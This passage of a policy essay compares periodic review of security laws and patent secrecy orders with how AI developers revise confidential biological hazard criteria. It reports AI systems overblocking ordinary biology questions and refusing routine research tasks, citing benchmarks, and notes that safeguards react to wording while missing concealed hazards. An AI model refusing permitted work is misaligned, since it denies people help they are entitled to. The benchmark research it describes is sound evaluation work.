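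Counting entries also misses changes in scope. Lowering the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 makes suppliers examine many more orders without adding an organism to any list. A definition based on function can restrict sequences from organisms that no official has named. An AI developer's criteria could broaden in the same way if staff replaced ten narrow entries with one rule against "advanced virology".

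Wrongly removing an agent from a list could do far more harm than wrongly adding one, so regulators have good reason to ask for more evidence before a removal. They have less excuse for taking three years to propose a removal after their experts have finished discussing it, because they gain no new evidence while the proposal awaits a signature.

Under the current system, the least examined additions are also as permanent as the rest. CDC was probably right to add the SARS hybrids without waiting for public comments, but the reasons for such a decision may look different two years later. An entry that skips the usual scrutiny should have its own early review date, with a named person responsible for presenting the evidence on both sides.

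## Sunset clauses in security law and yearly renewal of patent secrecy

When officials miss a review of the select agent list, every agent stays on it. Congress has set a stricter kind of deadline for several security laws, which expire on a set date unless it renews them. Some of these deadlines led Congress to rewrite the law, while others led only to a routine extension. Thousands of chemical sites were left without federal security inspections when one law expired. The law behind US export controls also expired, but presidents kept the controls in force under a different law. Patent secrecy is the closest match to an expiry date on each entry in a developer's criteria, because a secrecy order on an invention normally ends after a year unless an agency asks to renew it.

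### What each renewal of section 702 changed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time, so they didn't need a court order for each target. The agencies also picked up messages from Americans who were in contact with a target, and Congress has argued most about when officials may search for those messages.

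Congress first passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act of August 2007, with a term of 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and that July Congress enacted section 702, which also had an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal has set another expiry date, and Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law.

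In 2012 Congress extended section 702 for five years without significant changes. The next renewal, in January 2018, directed the Attorney General to adopt rules for searching the collected messages. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases.

The 2024 renewal went much further, with 56 changes by its supporters' count, according to the news site CyberScoop. Congress made them after learning of hundreds of thousands of improper searches. FBI staff now needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search for information about an American, and approval from the bureau's deputy director if that person was a politician or journalist. With narrow exceptions, they could no longer search solely for evidence of a crime. Congress also banned the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target.

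The same renewal widened the government's powers. Agencies could now collect intelligence on the international drug trade and demand help from more kinds of company, including many that merely had access to communications equipment. The renewal also required that officials be able to use the collected intelligence to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. Critics had used the deadline to win new limits, but the agencies' supporters had an equally good chance to use it to seek more powers.

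One of the new safeguards, a requirement that the FBI audit every search for an American, would expire after two years or once the Attorney General certified that the bureau had an internal process for doing so. An AI developer should be wary of copying this, because an end date on a duty to test or monitor its system would remove protection.

The number of FBI searches did fall. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) gives these totals for the terms that FBI staff used to search for Americans:

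| Twelve months to the end of November | Search terms |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2025 figure is 87 per cent lower than the 2023 figure. ODNI attributes the fall to technical controls, new policies and more cautious staff. But the 2024 period began more than four months before Congress passed the reforms, so the reforms can't explain the whole fall. The count may also be incomplete. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites press reports that agencies used filter tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, some searches were missing from both the audits and the annual total.

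### The 2026 deadline

The 2024 Act set the next expiry for 20 April 2026. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* called this two-year term the shortest in any renewal. Congress had therefore committed itself to debating renewal again soon, but it couldn't agree on a result.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026), President Trump wanted to extend the surveillance powers for 18 months without changes. House leaders first offered a five-year renewal with revisions, then tried Trump's version. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the 18-month extension, and shortly after 2 a.m. the House agreed to a ten-day one.

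At the end of April the House passed a longer renewal with modest reforms, including criminal penalties for deliberate misuse. Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Congress instead passed a 45-day extension, described in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Six weeks later, the House failed to pass another short extension and left for recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

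| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2026 | Congress extends section 702 to 30 April |
| 29 April | The House votes 235 to 191 for a renewal to April 2029 |
| 30 April | Congress passes a 45-day extension, with a House vote of 261 to 111 |
| 5 June | The Senate votes 52 to 47 against taking up the House's longer renewal |
| 11 June | The House fails to pass a third short extension |
| 12 June | Section 702 lapses |
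| 17 March 2027 | The last court approval runs out |

Some of the opposition was mostly about who would lead ODNI rather than the law's text. Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead it temporarily. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewal then collapsed. The Republican leader in the Senate also worried about a "weaponized" intelligence director, according to McDaniel (2026). A power can lapse because legislators distrust the person who would use it, even if most of them think the power is worth having.

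Collection continued after the lapse because existing orders last until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies had about nine months left. Companies still had to comply with the instructions they had received, and they kept their protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court had set a precedent in 2008, when it enforced an instruction that officials had issued before the Protect America Act expired.

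In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he feared that companies might eventually refuse to help. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports his testimony and the American Prospect's view that the real deadline is now March 2027. The transition clause prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also let Congress miss the first deadline with few immediate consequences.

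Section 702 was still lapsed as of 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew it through the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups objected to that plan because it would give legislators no separate vote on requiring a warrant for searches about Americans.

If Congress does nothing, then from March the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify other ways to collect the information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

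### The lapse of section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. Before 2001, the equivalent power covered only the records of transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. Officials also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent.

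Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, but kept expiry dates for section 215 and for "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions of section 215 by the end of 2019, several of them for a year or less.

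Two of these extensions brought substantial reform. In 2006 Congress required applicants to show reasonable grounds for believing that the records were relevant, whereas the original law had required them only to state a purpose. Congress also required senior FBI officials to approve requests for sensitive records, such as library and medical records.

The second reform followed Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which revealed that the National Security Agency had used section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress revived it in a law that ended this bulk collection. The leaks gave legislators a reason to change the law, and the deadline meant that defenders of the old version could no longer preserve it by blocking a vote.

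Congress later extended the revised power to 15 March 2020. Four days before that date, the House passed a bill to renew it for three years with modest reforms. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the House allowed no committee revisions or floor amendments. JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020) records that the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16, two months after the deadline. The two chambers never agreed on a final text, and a year later the power had still not been restored.

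The law on business records reverted to its October 2001 wording, which covered a short list of businesses and set a stricter test. A transition clause let officials keep using the newer power for investigations that had begun, or offences that might have occurred, before the lapse. The Justice Department warned of a gap in national security. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The New York Times that because of the clause, several more weeks without the newer power might make little practical difference. The clause helps less as time passes, since it doesn't cover a new investigation into a new event.

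This lapse hurt investigators but gave critics of section 215 much of what they wanted. They had spent years asking for tighter limits, and the old law was tighter than any compromise Congress had considered.

### Chemical sites after July 2023

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were meant to stop terrorists from releasing dangerous chemicals or stealing them to make weapons. Congress created the programme in 2006 as a temporary measure and extended it several times. Companies that held certain quantities of listed chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department then required more than 3,000 sites it considered high-risk to follow security plans it had approved.

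On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly in the Senate, and the programme's authority ran out on 28 July. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

The department's inspectors could no longer make compulsory visits or enforce the approved plans. Companies no longer had to report new stocks of listed chemicals, and the department stopped checking the names of people with access to high-risk sites against its terrorist watch list. The department still offered voluntary advice. Separate federal rules on preventing chemical accidents remained, but they don't replace checks against theft or sabotage.

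Many companies probably kept the fences, locks and guards they had already paid for. Newer sites are more worrying, because a company that began storing a listed chemical after the lapse had no federal duty under the programme to report or protect it. It is hard to know how much security has worsened, because the inspections that would have shown it have stopped.

Almost every member of the House who voted wanted to keep the programme, so its lapse was clearly not a judgement that it had outlived its purpose. An AI developer could make the same mistake and let an entry on pandemic viruses lapse if a single absent or uncooperative approver could prevent its renewal.

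### Export controls under emergency powers

The Export Administration Act of 1979 regulated exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, including equipment and pathogens that could help someone make biological weapons. The Act also required the government to maintain the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, which officials rarely used.

The Act expired in 1994. Congress revived it in 2000, but only until August 2001. Both times it lapsed, the President declared a national emergency and kept the export rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict trade during emergencies. Presidents extended the second emergency every year until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no general expiry date.

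Exporters therefore faced much the same licensing rules after the lapse as before. Enforcement was weaker in some respects, because the emergency law originally had lower maximum fines and export-control agents lost the police powers the old Act had given them. The agents had to work as specially deputised US marshals instead.

The Act had also let the Commerce Department keep information from licence applications confidential. After it expired, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sued for some of that information under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could still withhold it, so the secrecy, like the export controls, continued past the expiry date Congress had set.

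Without the emergency powers, the country could have lost its controls on sensitive exports while Congress argued, but those powers also allowed Congress to leave an outdated Cold War statute unreplaced for 17 years after its final lapse. An AI developer would have an equally easy substitute if its entry on one virus expired but a broad rule against "dangerous virology" remained. Staff could keep refusing the same questions under the broad rule without ever explaining why.

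### Yearly secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors as well as government researchers. Under it, the US Patent and Trademark Office shows defence agencies any patent application whose publication might endanger national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and face prison.

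A secrecy order lasts no more than a year. The patent office can renew it for up to another year at a time, but only if the head of the agency concerned notifies the office of an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law makes exceptions for wars and national emergencies, when orders last until some months after the war or emergency ends. President Harry Truman declared such an emergency in 1950, and it remained in effect until 1978, so the yearly deadline had little force for most of the law's first three decades.

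According to official figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, 5,241 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2011. The patent office issued 143 new orders that year and rescinded 37. By the end of fiscal 2022 the total was just over 6,000, so new orders outnumbered rescissions by about 70 a year on average.

The 37 rescissions in 2011 amounted to 0.7 per cent of the orders in force at the start of the year. At that rate, the government would take almost a century to lift half of the orders. Some inventions, such as components of nuclear weapons, may stay dangerous that long, but most military electronics surely don't. Agencies therefore seem to renew nearly all orders as a matter of routine.

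These totals don't prove that every renewal is careless, because an agency that asks for secrecy only in exceptional cases should end up with orders that deserve to last. They also leave out partial changes, such as permits that let an inventor disclose the invention to particular people or companies. Only an independent check of a sample would show how many orders still had a sound reason, as with the pages that agencies withhold from declassification.

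The renewal rule gives agencies little incentive to review secrecy orders closely. Wrongly lifting an order could help an enemy, while keeping an unnecessary one mostly harms the inventor. Inventors know which invention the order covers, and they can ask the agency to lift it, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. When an AI system refuses someone's biology question, that person usually has none of these advantages, so a developer renewing its confidential criteria each year would face even less outside pressure.

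An inventor may still be barred from publishing after a secrecy order ends if the invention contains classified information or nuclear secrets, because separate laws cover those subjects.

### Reform, routine renewal, gaps and substitutes

The outcomes depended as much on what surrounded each deadline as on the deadline itself:

| Outcome | Clearest cases | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | Section 702 in 2018 and 2024, section 215 in 2006 and 2015 | Critics had evidence or public concern behind them, and supporters needed their votes |
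| Routine renewal | Section 702 in 2012, most patent secrecy orders | Renewal was easy, and critics had too little influence to demand changes |
| Harmful gap | Chemical security from July 2023 | Congress missed the date, and approved plans stopped being enforceable |
| Substitution by another power | Export controls from 1994 to 2000 and from 2001 to 2018 | The President could use a different law |

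The lapses of sections 215 and 702 don't fit neatly into one row. Both risked creating a gap, but transition clauses reduced it. The end of section 215 also restored stricter limits. Section 702 may later move into the last row if a president tries to continue the programme by executive order.

Only the patent system puts expiry dates on individual decisions. Congress could spend months on section 702 because it was a single law that newspapers covered. Agencies have to renew about 6,000 patent secrecy orders a year, and few will ever be debated in public. A developer whose hazard criteria contained 400 entries, each with its own expiry date, would be in a situation closer to the patent system's.

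### How much scrutiny the deadlines brought

Case histories can't show how much a law's expiry date contributed to its reform. Snowden's leaks might have forced Congress to restrict section 215 even if the law had been permanent. A fair test would compare similar powers with and without expiry dates, but Congress doesn't assign the dates at random. In 2006, it kept them on some of the Patriot Act's most disputed provisions and removed them from 14 others. If the disputed provisions later received more attention, the cause could be the controversy rather than the expiry dates.

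The mixed record of sunset reviews in the US states is of little use for judging sunset clauses on secret surveillance, because those reviews mostly concerned ordinary agencies and regulations, which outsiders can examine much more easily.

The "lone wolf" provision is an example of weak scrutiny. Congress added it in 2004 so that officials could watch a suspected foreign terrorist without linking the person to a foreign government or terrorist group. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never relied on the provision in an investigation. An unused power might be worth keeping for a rare emergency, but Congress still extended this one six more times before letting it lapse alongside section 215 in 2020.

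Congress prepared better for the 2026 deadline. The 2024 Act required the Justice Department's inspector general to report on the FBI's searches within 545 days, about six months before section 702 was due to expire. The report had to assess whether the FBI was following the rules and which reforms had caused any improvement. Legislators could then debate independent findings as well as the agencies' own claims.

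Secrecy still kept important evidence out of the debate. The surveillance court's March 2026 approval was classified, and leading senators from both parties asked the government to publish it within 15 days. The government had apparently not done so by 22 June, ten days after the law lapsed. The court had reportedly criticised the unlogged filter searches, yet the FBI's director was telling Congress that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. An AI developer's renewal committee would have a similar problem if the team defending an entry also chose which test results the committee saw. The committee should receive independent results months before the expiry date, including those that count against renewal.

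## How AI developers revise their biological safeguards

Anthropic revised its biological hazard criteria in August 2026, although no expiry date or public review date required it to. Two months earlier, the company had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and users had complained from the start. The revision is probably the best-documented case of an AI developer changing confidential criteria. It was much faster than any government review described so far, but Anthropic published little that would let outsiders judge the result.

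### From the June launch to the August revision

When the safety classifier blocked a biology request to Fable 5, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to HLTH (2026), and later Opus 5. A pupil with a homework question might not notice the difference, but a researcher lost the abilities that made the stronger model worth using.

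pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting. Other users found that harmless questions triggered it too, and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June its safeguards would start out conservative and improve over time. In August, Anthropic explained that the broad block had let it release the model for other kinds of work while it refined the classifier. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. That is a reasonable case for a temporary block, but Anthropic didn't tell users when the block would end.

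Staff revised the criteria by rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution and describing harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced training examples from the new text and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends.

All this took less than two months from the launch, whereas removing *Brucella* from the select agent list took 58 months. A developer that can work this quickly can't plausibly blame retraining if it leaves an obsolete entry in place for years.

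Since 7 August, Fable 5 has answered many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school or university biology, and has given health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic accepts that the remaining blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design make Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

### What the 85 per cent figure leaves out

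In its own tests, Anthropic found that the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. Its later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the figure more narrowly, as an 85 per cent fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These two descriptions agree only if nearly all the fallbacks were on elementary questions. Suppose 1,000 requests triggered a fallback before the change, 900 of them elementary and 100 from professional researchers. Cutting the elementary group by 85 per cent leaves 135. If the 100 research requests still trigger fallbacks, the total is 235, a cut of 76.5 per cent. If half the original requests had come from researchers, the total would have fallen by only 42.5 per cent. Axios reported 85 per cent fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which could lead a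 virologist to wrongly expect the same reduction for research requests.

A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show whether the classifier has become more accurate. It could be letting through more harmless questions, more dangerous ones or both, and there would be no fallbacks at all if it were switched off. Anthropic's check on harmful requests matters more, but the company didn't give its results as a number.

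| Part of the revision | What Anthropic disclosed | What it did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Broad subjects that it now allows or still restricts | The text of the constitution |
| The reviewers | Experts inside and outside the company commented | Who they were, what they objected to and what changed as a result |
| Missed hazards | The new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests | How many it missed before and after the change |
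| The next review | A promise to keep refining the safeguards | A date, or an event that would require one |

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the text, and reviewers may want to stay anonymous. But an overall rate of missed hazards seems unlikely to help an attacker much if it isn't broken down by subject, and the date of the next review would hardly help at all.

### Changes after August

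On 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year (Anthropic, *Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Biologists who took one still couldn't use the company's strongest public model for most of their professional work.

Five days later Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is only for vetted users. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help create chemical or biological weapons, partly through an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. The model was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next risk tier in the company's policy, so Anthropic kept the Mythos 5 safeguards.

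The launch therefore prompted a review, but the test for changing the safeguards was coarse. A model can improve considerably without reaching the next tier, and criteria written for its predecessor may not cover some of the new help it can give. Outsiders also had little chance to check the decision. Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for several other risks, but according to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks.

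Anthropic mainly accommodates professional biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users models with looser biology rules. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and in September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply for advanced access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds a newer model to the programme but doesn't mention any further revision of the general biology rules.

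Comparing two versions of one model is one way to estimate how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent. The 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that Anthropic gave for an earlier round of the same test, so it could easily be chance. A test made up of virology and toxicology tasks would give better evidence of the biology rules' effect.

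New evidence can also call for tighter criteria. In September The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found examples where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, a claim that met some scepticism. The report doesn't connect the finding to any change in the criteria. Under protections introduced in 2025, Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks and stolen credentials, which can alert it to such problems early.

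### OpenAI's alternative of vetting users

OpenAI safeguards GPT-Rosalind, its series of models for life sciences research, mainly by checking who the users are. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records the launch in April for qualified business customers in the United States. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology requests, though the model should still refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI's flagship models, it has no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers as it produces them. OpenAI uses classifiers, account records and, where available, specialist reviewers to look for misuse, and it can restrict or withdraw a customer's access.

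Before granting access, OpenAI checks that an organisation has a legitimate purpose, proper oversight and secure systems. The organisation must then limit access to the model to staff who need it, and revoke access when they no longer do.

This arrangement still needs hazard criteria, because reviewers must decide whether a flagged conversation fits the customer's vaccine project or suggests something more dangerous. If the criteria are too broad, the customer may have to answer some awkward questions but will usually have received the help it wanted. Criteria that are too narrow or out of date may mean that reviewers never notice a dangerous answer the customer has already received.

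OpenAI has a separate scheme for vetted organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and keep controls against rogue insiders. The terms suggest periodic reviews of who has access as one such control. They do not set a schedule for OpenAI to review its own biological rules. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the company says only that it may update the safeguards as it learns from their use.

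### When access relieves pressure on the general rule

Some content is too dangerous to give to everyone but necessary for legitimate research. Marshall and colleagues include detailed questions about engineering viruses in this category, and recommend that models answer them only for verified scientists. Trusted access is a sensible permanent arrangement for such content. The general rule isn't out of date, so there is no harm if researchers stop complaining about it.

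An obsolete rule is different. Once regulators license a vaccine for the invented Marlow virus, anyone should be able to ask about growing it. If the rule still blocks those questions, a large vaccine company can get trusted access and stop complaining. A student, a small veterinary laboratory or a scientist in a country outside the programme still can't get an answer, and has much less influence over the developer. GPT-Rosalind's early customers included Amgen and Moderna, the kind of companies whose complaints a developer would be most eager to settle.

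OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers vetted access to select institutions. Anthropic's August announcement similarly promised an access programme for professional biologists, but did not promise to narrow the general rules on virology or toxicology. Both companies may be right to keep their general rules, but neither has said how it would notice if some of them became unnecessary.

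Trusted access can also help correct the general rule, because it shows what researchers ask when they are allowed to. Every few months, staff could review a sample of vetted users' requests and mark those that would have been safe to answer for anyone. If many of the marked requests concerned the same entry, staff should narrow that entry for all users.

Privacy arrangements could make it harder for developers to revise their safeguards. Under Anthropic's new system for business customers, the customer keeps the stored data and, by default, carries out any human review. Anthropic would need customers to report mistaken blocks or agree to share some of their requests.

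Commercial interests may also help. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic's biologists should soon notice rules that hinder their work, unless they are also exempt.

### Review duties in company policies and laws

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and explains what they will do about them. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of twelve such policies, nine of which specify how often the company must evaluate its models. For example, the version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 called for a full assessment once a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements.

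These evaluations test what a model can do, and so whether it needs safeguards, but not whether each entry in the criteria is still correct. A model could go through four evaluations while its classifier still treated the Marlow virus as having no vaccine.

Laws now require regular reviews as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most capable models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

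| Source of the duty | Minimum frequency | What the developer must review |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Once a year | Its published safety framework |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Once a year | Its published safety framework |
| EU code of practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is inadequate | Its safety framework |
| EU code of practice, for a company's most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions | Its report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards |

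None of these duties expressly requires a developer to re-examine individual entries in a classifier's rules. A company might write in its framework that it "uses classifiers to restrict dangerous biology". That sentence would stay true however outdated the restrictions became, so the company could review the framework every year and find nothing to change.

The six-monthly report in the EU code comes closest to a mandatory periodic review, because it must describe the safeguards and their limitations. An official who read it could ask when the company last revised its biological rules. SB 53 also requires a developer to explain how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but that review happens only when the developer is considering a launch.

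The American laws also address only one of the two errors. Anterola and colleagues summarise the catastrophic risks the laws cover as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A missed hazard could plainly meet that test. Neither law would have required Anthropic to correct Fable 5's refusal to explain blood test results, because that refusal could not have caused harm on that scale.

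SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive details from their published frameworks for public safety and other reasons. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. A legislature could extend the same rules to hazard criteria, which would also stop developers from deleting old versions to avoid releasing them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. According to Anterola and colleagues, the 2026 version dropped the category without settling the threshold. They could identify the change because both versions were public. If a company dropped a category from its confidential biological rules, outsiders would have to infer the change from how its AI system behaved.

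### Testing for outdated criteria from outside

Researchers can make such inferences with a refusal benchmark, a fixed set of requests that they put to many models. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, runs one called BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write its 542 prompts, which then went through three rounds of expert review. They sorted the prompts by who should get an answer:

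| Prompts | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk topics, such as evading DNA screening | 249 | No general user |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten developers. The share of prompts refused in the two restricted groups ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, depending on the model. Every model answered at least 75 per cent of the harmless prompts, and many answered all of them. Most wrong refusals were on questions close to the boundary between harmless and restricted.

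Repeated tests also showed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse almost 30 per cent more of the restricted prompts during the three months in which SecureBio finished the work, without refusing more of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer restricted prompts than before, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Outsiders can therefore detect a revision that the developer doesn't publicise, but they can't tell from the scores whether staff meant to narrow the rules or made a mistake.

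BioTIER is less suited to finding one obsolete entry. If only one of the 144 harmless prompts concerned the Marlow virus, correcting the entry would raise the score by 0.7 percentage points. Each prompt is labeled with its subject and any organism it names, so researchers can look at smaller groups. But the benchmark's classification of what is dangerous can also go out of date. If neither the benchmark nor the developer's criteria accounted for the new vaccine, the developer would get full marks for refusing.

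A researcher who uses the test and counts only refusals could also miss the restrictions on a system like Fable 5, which often passes a restricted question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. SecureBio plans to add prompts in other languages, jailbreak tests and scores for answer quality, which would make this rerouting easier to detect.

BioSecBench-Refusal tests whether AI agents will carry out research tasks. Its main developer, LatchBio, makes data software for biologists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Fourteen specialists wrote them, and the team tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it act as an agent.

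These systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks before they reached the model, while the model refused only 4 per cent, so retraining the model would have had little effect on most of those refusals.

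LatchBio thinks the safeguards react mainly to wording. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", whereas a hazard could go unnoticed in a file describing a protein's structure. LatchBio cites a correlation of 0.91 between the systems' refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks. This is weak evidence, because the correlation would also be high if some developers were more cautious than others about everything. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks is better evidence, although the specialists had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words.

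In another version of the test, the agents judged whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 per cent. The larger gain is only about three more tasks out of 46, and LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary.

Overblocking looks rare in BioTIER and common in BioSecBench-Refusal, mostly because they test different kinds of requests. BioTIER's harmless prompts cover knowledge that anyone should be able to get, while many of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal involve professional work that BioTIER might reserve for verified researchers. Anthropic's August revision would probably reduce Fable 5's overblocking on BioTIER's harmless prompts but do little for the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. A developer that reported only one of these results could give a very misleading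 picture of how often its model overblocks.

### Launches and complaints set the timetable

The public evidence suggests that developers revise their detailed biological rules mainly in response to launches and complaints. Anthropic imposed its broad block because it was launching a stronger model, and narrowed the block after two months of user frustration. It reconsidered its safeguards when it launched Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's safety advisers approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as part of its release.

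The companies may also have unpublished internal review dates, and the shifts SecureBio found show that they adjust their systems more often than their announcements suggest. But outsiders can't tell when a review is late if the schedule is private. The laws do set schedules for frameworks and reports, but those documents can stay accurate while the underlying rules go out of date.

Complaints worked well for Fable 5 because almost everyone who asked about biology ran into the block. They would work much less well for an outdated rule on one livestock virus, which might inconvenience a few dozen vets. Each would see only a weaker answer or an unexplained refusal, and most would probably look elsewhere.

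## Whether a review of secret criteria can work

A scheduled review would make staff look at outdated rules that few users complain about, but a sceptic could reply that no review will do much good while the rules are secret. The argument has three premises:

1. A useful review needs evidence of a rule's costs and errors from the people it affects.
2. Those people can supply the evidence only if they know the rule.
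3. The rule is secret, so they don't know it.

The review will therefore hear mainly from the people who wrote the rule, and they are unlikely to find much wrong with it.

When agencies carried out their five-yearly reviews of classification guides in 2012, most consulted no outsiders, and few reported any change in what they kept secret. They could have consulted outsiders but mostly didn't try, so their record is better evidence that they were reluctant to do so than that a review of secret criteria can't work.

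### What users can report without seeing the rule

Reviewers can find some errors without hearing from users. If regulators licensed a vaccine for the invented Marlow virus, for example, reviewers could learn of it from the medical news and delete the entry that assumed there was none. Missed hazards rarely produce complaints, so reviewers have to look for those themselves. Outsiders can also measure results without reading the rules, as they do with refusal benchmarks for AI models. NIST has run monthly baseline tests of DNA-order screening since August 2025.

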